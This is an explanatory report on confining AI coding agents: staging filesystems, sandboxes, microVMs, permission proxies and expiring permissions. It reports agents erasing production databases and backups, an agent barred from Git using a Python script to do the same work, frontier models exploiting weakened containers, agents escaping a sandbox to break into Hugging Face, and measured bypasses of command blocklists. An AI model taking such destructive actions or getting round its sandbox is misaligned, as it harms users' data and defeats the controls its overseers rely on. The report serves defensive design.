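Among the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. In 17% the user permanently lost some of the affected data, and in 23% all of it. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

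### Staging changes and going back

YoloFS, a filesystem from the same researchers, holds an agent's changes for review, and only the user can commit them. It also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source code, but the user still had to decide whether to keep them.

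The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. A real installation may change thousands of files, and both the agent and the user could miss the one that matters. YoloFS also reduced how often the user had to step in, from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task on 112 routine file tasks, and Claude Code succeeded about as often with it (99%) as without it (98%).

Git offers some of the same protection, but it doesn't cover ignored files or files outside the project. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete unless something protects it. Backups have a similar weakness. Qu and colleagues cite a first-hand account from the company PocketOS, where a Cursor agent erased the production database along with the backups stored on the same volume. A backup drive that stays plugged in to Maya's workstation is exposed in the same way.

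### What nobody can undo

Staging works because a file's old contents can stay where they are until the user decides. Many other effects have no such waiting state.

| Effect | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes or deletes a file that has a separate copy | Restore the copy | Work done since the copy was made |
| It deletes the only copy of a file | Recovery software, sometimes | Often a permanent loss |
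| It reveals a password or access key | Cancel it and issue a new one | Anything someone did with it first |
| It reveals personal or confidential information | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge |
| It sends a message | Send a correction | Whatever the reader has already done |

A harness therefore has to stop a disclosure before it happens. When an agent tries to open a protected path, YoloFS pauses and asks the user about that path, whichever command made the attempt. With a hosted model, the check has to come before the file is read. Checking a later upload is too late, because the tool result already carries the secret to the provider.

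YoloFS stages only changes to files, so it doesn't cover emails, payments or changes to online accounts. Changes made by a service that was already running, such as the Docker daemon, would presumably not be staged either, since the service works on the real files. For actions that aren't staged, a harness can save a draft for the user to send, or show the recipient and content and ask for confirmation. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse would also mean fewer prompts and so less approval fatigue.

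Even staging is an awkward fit for Maya's clean-up. The deletions free no disk space until she commits them, and after that she can't undo them. She has to decide from a list of folders, so the list needs to show which ones have no other copy.

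## Confinement by sandboxes, virtual machines and separate executors

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach. If it blocks access to the user's SSH key, a command that tries to read the key fails, whether the attempt resulted from an injected instruction, a vague request or a missing quotation mark. The limits can come from the operating system, from a container or virtual machine, or from running the commands on another computer.

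### What each boundary shares with the host

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the user's own kernel but restricts what they can do. On macOS, Seatbelt has the kernel check each operation against a profile of allowed operations. On Linux, developers combine several mechanisms. Landlock lets a program give up access to files that its account could open, and every program it starts inherits the restriction. Namespaces give a process its own view of the system, so a command in a network namespace with no outside connection can't reach the internet. Windows has AppContainers, which confine many Microsoft Store apps, and restricted tokens, which remove permissions from a process before it starts.

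A container also uses the host's kernel, but it starts with its own system files, and the host's files are absent unless someone shares a folder with it. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own stripped-down kernel.

| Boundary | Kernel | Files the commands can see | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's | The host's files, except those the rules hide | A flaw in the kernel or a gap in the rules |
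| Container | The host's, or on a Mac that of a Linux virtual machine | Its own system files and any shared folders | A flaw in the kernel or the container software |
| MicroVM | Its own | Its own system files and any shared folders | A flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine |
| Separate computer | Its own, on other hardware | Whatever someone copies there | A route back over the network |

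*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes microVMs as stronger than containers because code inside them can't reach the host's kernel. It doesn't rank microVMs against Seatbelt, since which is stronger depends on the attacks the user is worried about.

Containers have failed. Rashidi lists a 2024 flaw, since fixed, that let a specially made container reach the host's files. The flaw was in a program that many agent sandboxes use to start containers. He also describes SandboxEscapeBench, which weakened containers in known ways and found that capable frontier models could locate and exploit the weaknesses. Professionally run sandboxes can fail too. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, used a chain of vulnerabilities to leave their sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

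Even so, the choice of kernel probably matters less to Maya than what she shares with the agent. A microVM with open network access and her whole home folder attached would expose her SSH key, while a Seatbelt profile that hides the key would protect it.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Prasakis classes the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and xAI's Grok Build as relying on the host's kernel or a language's runtime rather than on a virtual machine. The defaults differ between products. Codex's sandbox blocks the network unless the user allows it, which is why Maya's morning build failed. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It works on macOS and Linux. On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user runs it inside WSL2, which provides Linux in a small virtual machine.

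Once the sandbox is on, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The list of permitted websites starts empty, and a proxy on the user's machine checks every connection. When a command needs a new site, Claude Code asks the user or, in auto mode, lets the classifier decide.

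Some files inside the project stay read-only because changing them could widen the agent's access or start a program outside the sandbox. They include Claude Code's settings, VS Code's settings folder and Git's hooks. Codex has a similar default.

Claude Code's sandbox confines only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. On Linux, the sandbox can block local sockets, such as the Docker daemon's, only if the user has installed an optional component.

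Commands can also end up running outside the sandbox in two ways. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. And when a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can submit it to run again outside. The user decides whether to allow this in manual mode and the classifier decides in auto mode, but if the user has bypassed permission checks, the command runs without approval. A rule that allows a particular command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. Maya may have written that rule months earlier to avoid a routine prompt, without thinking about sandboxes. Separate settings turn off the fallback and the retry, and a company that depends on the sandbox should change both.

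### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Claude Code's default file rules stop a command from altering Maya's SSH key but not from reading it, so with an open network the command could send the key to a stranger. Maya could also block commands from reading the key, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so she would have to remember and name every other secret on the computer.

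Now suppose commands can reach only one website but can write anywhere. They can't send the key directly to a stranger. But they could change her shell's startup file or Claude Code's settings, and the next program to use the changed file would run with her full network access. Anthropic gives the same two examples to explain why a sandbox needs both kinds of limit, and it doesn't let a project's settings turn off the file limits.

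An exception to one limit can also undo the other. If Maya lets a single script in the project folder run outside the sandbox because it needs the network, the agent can edit that script before it runs and use it to get around the file limits too.

### One policy for repairing a project

Suppose Maya's agent has to repair the shop's payment library by installing a newer version and running the tests. It needs the project, the compilers and the package registry, the website from which her tools download libraries. A policy for this task could look like this:

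| Resource | Rule | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Readable files | The project folder and installed tools, but nothing else in Maya's home folder | The agent reads customer data or a password that someone left in the project |
| Writable files | The project and a temporary folder, except files that configure agents, editors or Git hooks | It deletes uncommitted work, or writes code that does damage when Maya later runs it |
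| Network | The package registry only | It installs a malicious package, or hides data in a request to the registry |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox, but a proxy adds a read-only token to requests to the registry | It downloads private packages that the task doesn't need |

Claude Code's settings can express most of this. Maya should write the reading rule as a permission rule, because permission rules apply both to Claude Code's own file-reading tool and to sandboxed commands. A rule that is only in the sandbox settings won't stop the file-reading tool.

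For the last row, Claude Code can mask a credential so that commands receive only a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to the sites Maya has listed. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which it can do only with an experimental setting turned on. If she lists no sites for the token, the proxy will add it to requests to every permitted site.

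As with the database helper's password, hiding the token doesn't prevent its misuse. The policy specifies a read-only token so that a misled agent can't use it to publish a harmful version of her company's library.

The network rule has a similar weakness. A list of permitted sites limits where the agent can send data, but many sites accept data from anyone. Suppose Maya adds GitHub because one library is available only there. The agent could then post her customer data to an attacker's GitHub repository. Anthropic warns about such broad permissions. It also warns that its proxy relies on the site name the command supplies and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach a different site under a permitted name.

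With a hosted model, whatever the agent reads also still goes to the provider.

The policy keeps the SSH key, the browser's cookies and Maya's other projects out of reach of the agent's shell commands. But it can't stop the agent from doing the wrong thing inside the project, so she still needs Git or a backup.

### Where to put the harness and its keys

A sandbox around each command does not confine the harness, its file tools or its helpers. For users who want everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in the company's separate sandbox program. An error in a file tool then exposes only what is inside that boundary.

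However, the harness needs a key to call the model, so moving the harness inside the boundary brings the key in too. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) explain in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that the key must stay hidden from the software that uses it. Their solution, like Prasakis's, is a proxy outside the boundary that adds the key to each request.

A separate executor avoids this problem. In Anthropic's hosted design, for example, the harness runs outside the sandbox, which only receives commands. A developer can do the same at home with a second computer. This works only if every tool that accesses files or runs code uses the executor. If one MCP server still runs on Maya's workstation, an attacker who injects an instruction can still reach whatever that server can access.

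### SideKernel and Terok

SideKernel runs Claude Code on a Mac inside a microVM, a small Linux virtual machine. The user types one command in a project folder to start the machine with that folder attached. SideKernel is designed on the assumption that the agent is an attacker with full control inside the machine, regardless of what made it hostile, and it relies on Apple's virtualisation software to contain the agent.

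The agent works in the real folder, so it can still destroy the project. Any other file enters the sandbox only after the user approves it in a dialog on the Mac. If a program inside the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the Mac. This is convenient for testing a website but could also expose a malicious service. Prasakis accepts both risks because sharing the folder and ports makes the sandbox behave as users expect.

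Terok isolates the project more strictly by giving each task its own container and its own copy of the Git repository. The agent can freely commit and rearrange its work there, but nothing reaches the shared repository until the user has reviewed it and passed it on. The agent can't access Maya's uncommitted files, and its changes don't appear in her editor until she fetches them. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that the review is hard, especially if the agent tries to hide something, but Maya can review the finished work instead of every step.

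Terok also blocks outgoing connections except those on a list, and shows a desktop notification when the agent needs one that isn't listed. A vault on the host holds the credentials. The developers had expected the container alone to be enough, but added the other parts as they noticed more problems.

Terok runs tasks in a container by default, so its trust assumptions matter more than SideKernel's. Vyskočil and colleagues treat the model, its instructions and its code as untrusted, but they trust the host's kernel and the container software, and they leave container escapes out of scope. To guard against escapes, users can switch a task to a microVM, though that option is still experimental. Terok works with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents, while SideKernel supports only Claude Code.

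Neither paper reports attacks on its system or measures the system's speed, and Prasakis says that SideKernel has had no formal security review. Vyskočil and colleagues report no tests. Prasakis ran 23 tests of convenience, such as whether the user can paste an image into the agent's session or whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product, each passed 19, and three other microVM sandboxes passed 12.

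Those scores favour SideKernel because Prasakis designed both the product and the tests around the same user complaints and ran the tests alone, so the individual results are more useful than the totals. SideKernel can block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's model service, but it can't allow a chosen list of sites, and it has no store for the user's own secrets. It therefore can't enforce the network and credential rules in Maya's policy. Docker Sandboxes passed both tests.

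### Lists of forbidden commands

Many agents also check a command against a list before running it. This is simple to set up, but the user cares about effects, and the same effect can be produced in several ways. A file can be deleted by a command or a script, or overwritten by another program. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were barred from using the Git command and did the same work from a Python script. An agent may do this with no hostile purpose, just to find another way to finish the task.

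*One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) used an automated tool called ShellSieve to measure how common the weakness is in 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. It found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass tested.

A kernel-enforced sandbox doesn't have this problem, because it checks what a running process tries to open rather than the text of the command. A command list is a poor security boundary, but it can still warn of a careless mistake, such as a broad deletion inside a folder where the sandbox permits writing.

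### AgentWall's check before execution

A more general check covers the type of action and its target as well as the command's text. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program compares each proposed action with a policy, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user, and records the decision. The policy might allow reading inside the project, refuse access to SSH keys and require the user's approval to delete database records.

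If a sandbox allows access to a database, its file and network limits can't distinguish a query that counts orders from one that deletes them. AgentWall can, provided the request states the operation openly. But it can't determine what an approved script will do once it runs, whereas a sandbox restricts the script throughout.

Aravind tested AgentWall on 14 cases with its default policy, and 13 gave the expected decision. In the remaining case, AgentWall blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule meant to protect the whole disk matched any path beginning with the same character. Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average, so the delay is negligible unless the user has to answer.

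The tests show that the rules work on the actions they name. No test checked whether an unlisted command could achieve a forbidden effect, which is the weakness ShellSieve found in ordinary lists. Aravind acknowledges that AgentWall protects only actions that pass through it and isn't a full security boundary. The policy wouldn't apply to commands that an agent runs through a built-in shell tool that bypasses AgentWall.

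### Permissions that expire

Maya's repair needs access to the package registry for a minute or two, but her policy allows it for the whole session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named after this problem, in which a temporary permission stays available after the reason for it has ended. The paper's system, PORTICO, withdraws such permissions.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to one file and carry it through to a second. The user's side supplies a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, and when each permission ends. The agent begins with the first file, its test and the test program. The rest goes as follows:

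1. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract never permits it.
2. The agent requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues temporary references, called handles, for reading and writing it.
3. The agent edits the file using those handles.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

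The handles resemble Hardy's capabilities, except that they expire. Each works only for one task, one resource and one kind of action. The agent may remember the file's name, but the name alone no longer gives it access. PORTICO also runs the tests itself, because an agent's claim that it has finished could be wrong or come from an injected instruction.

A call runs only if no general ban covers it, the task is in the right phase, and the permission is either part of the starting set or still open. These conditions must be checked immediately before the action, because a permission could otherwise end between the check and its use, just as a file could change after Maya approves it.

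Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two behaved alike until a permission was due to end. After that, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse the permission, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of outdated writes, forbidden changes occurred in none of six cases with PORTICO and in all six with the other version.

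These results are almost true by definition, because the comparison system differs only in not withdrawing permissions. They confirm that PORTICO works as designed, but they don't show how often a real agent would misuse an old permission. A smaller but more informative result is that PORTICO blocked 84 forbidden requests over four tasks, up from 67, when the researcher showed the model a wider menu of possible actions under the same rules. Hiding options that the agent doesn't need may therefore reduce the number of forbidden requests it makes, though four tasks are very few.

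PORTICO depends on a correct contract and on every action passing through it. It has to work out which files and sites a shell command will affect, and if it can't classify a command, it refuses it or requires explicit approval. This is safer than a list of forbidden commands, which allows any command not on it, but it would interrupt unusual work.

Claude Code has a limited form of the same idea. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the model lists the sites that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those sites, and its access ends when it finishes. Maya's agent could reach the registry while installing the library but not while running the tests. In manual mode, a site that Maya approves stays open for the rest of the session, or for future sessions too if she chooses not to be asked again.

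### What the research has and hasn't compared

Rashidi surveyed 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and found none that shows whether a microVM or a system like PORTICO stops more attacks. Five of the papers cover isolation and six cover access control, but none of them tests its system against one of the other kind on the same attacks. The two approaches may work best together, but Rashidi found no experiment that measured this either. Gore tested a sandbox and command rules inside one harness, but he used different test cases for each, so his results don't show which control stops more attacks.

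Rashidi also points out that designers mostly test their defences against attacks they wrote themselves, and he recommends using ShellSieve's collection of bypasses instead. That collection would be a good test for AgentWall, or for the part of PORTICO that interprets commands, but of little use for testing Seatbelt or a microVM, which don't depend on recognising a command's text.

Another gap in his list is that access-control research assumes the policy is right. Santos-Grueiro is a partial exception, having examined faulty contracts. Contracts that granted too little blocked necessary work, those that granted too much increased exposure, and PORTICO enforced mistaken permissions just as it enforced correct ones. But that study doesn't show how often people write bad policies. Maya could easily add GitHub to hers and forget to remove it.

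Rashidi's search for the survey wasn't exhaustive, so he may have missed relevant comparisons. Eight of his 17 categories contain only one paper, and he infers several gaps from papers not citing one another.

### The cost in convenience

Confinement can add work for the user, but it can also save some. Anthropic presents Claude Code's sandbox partly as a way to reduce prompts, since commands can run without approval when the operating system limits what they can reach. In this mode, a sandboxed command can change project files without a prompt even when the user has asked to approve edits. Maya therefore loses a chance to notice a bad change, though the loss is small for people who approve 97% of prompts.

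A sandbox can stop ordinary tools from working. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted site, because they don't use the proxy. Docker doesn't work, and on a Mac neither does Git over SSH. If the shop's tests need a database running on Maya's Linux workstation, she has to let that test command run outside the sandbox, with no file or network limits. Several such exceptions, each reasonable on its own, can leave the agent with most of the access she meant to remove.

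Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Twenty-six of the 68 (38.2%) were running their agents in an isolated environment, and 35 had never done so. Of the 35 who never had, 21 hadn't considered it and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of the agent users worked in security, so the share of developers in general who isolate their agents is probably lower.

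Seven of those who had never used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If those sandboxes were on, the 38.2% undercounts people with some confinement. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have had no protection.

Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up again inside the sandbox, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow. Research systems also suggest that speed needn't be the main obstacle. According to Rashidi's survey, DeltaBox saves and restores an agent's environment within a few milliseconds by recording only what changed.

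The built-in sandbox is a sensible minimum for Maya if it hides her credential files and the agent can't retry commands outside it. A microVM or a separate computer is worth the extra setup when she works on projects from strangers or wants the agent to run unattended. If she would stop using that setup after a week, a built-in sandbox that she leaves on would protect her better.

### Agents that need the user's real applications

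Shell work is fairly easy to move into a sandbox, because a copy of the project behaves like the original. A screen task often depends on things that exist in only one place. If Maya asks an agent to answer her customers, it needs her mailbox. A new virtual desktop has no signed-in accounts, and signing in there gives the agent access to her mail again. The virtual machine would still protect the files on her workstation, but an attacker would mainly want to read her mail and send messages from her account.

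Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover screen control. The agent works on the user's actual desktop, and the user approves each application. Even a good sandbox around the harness would help little, because the browser or mail program the agent clicks in runs with its own permissions.

macOS provides a clear example of this in Apple Events, messages that let one program control another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default. Anthropic warns that allowing them removes the sandbox's protection against running code, because a confined command could start other applications that have no such limits.

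The available remedies limit what the agent can access. Maya could use a virtual desktop to test the shop's website with invented customers. For real mail, she could give the agent a separate account that receives only customer questions and can't be used to reset passwords for other accounts. ceLLMate, another system in Rashidi's survey, applies rules to a browser agent's web requests instead of its clicks. It could let an agent read orders but not refund them. However, it needs rules for each site and doesn't cover desktop applications.
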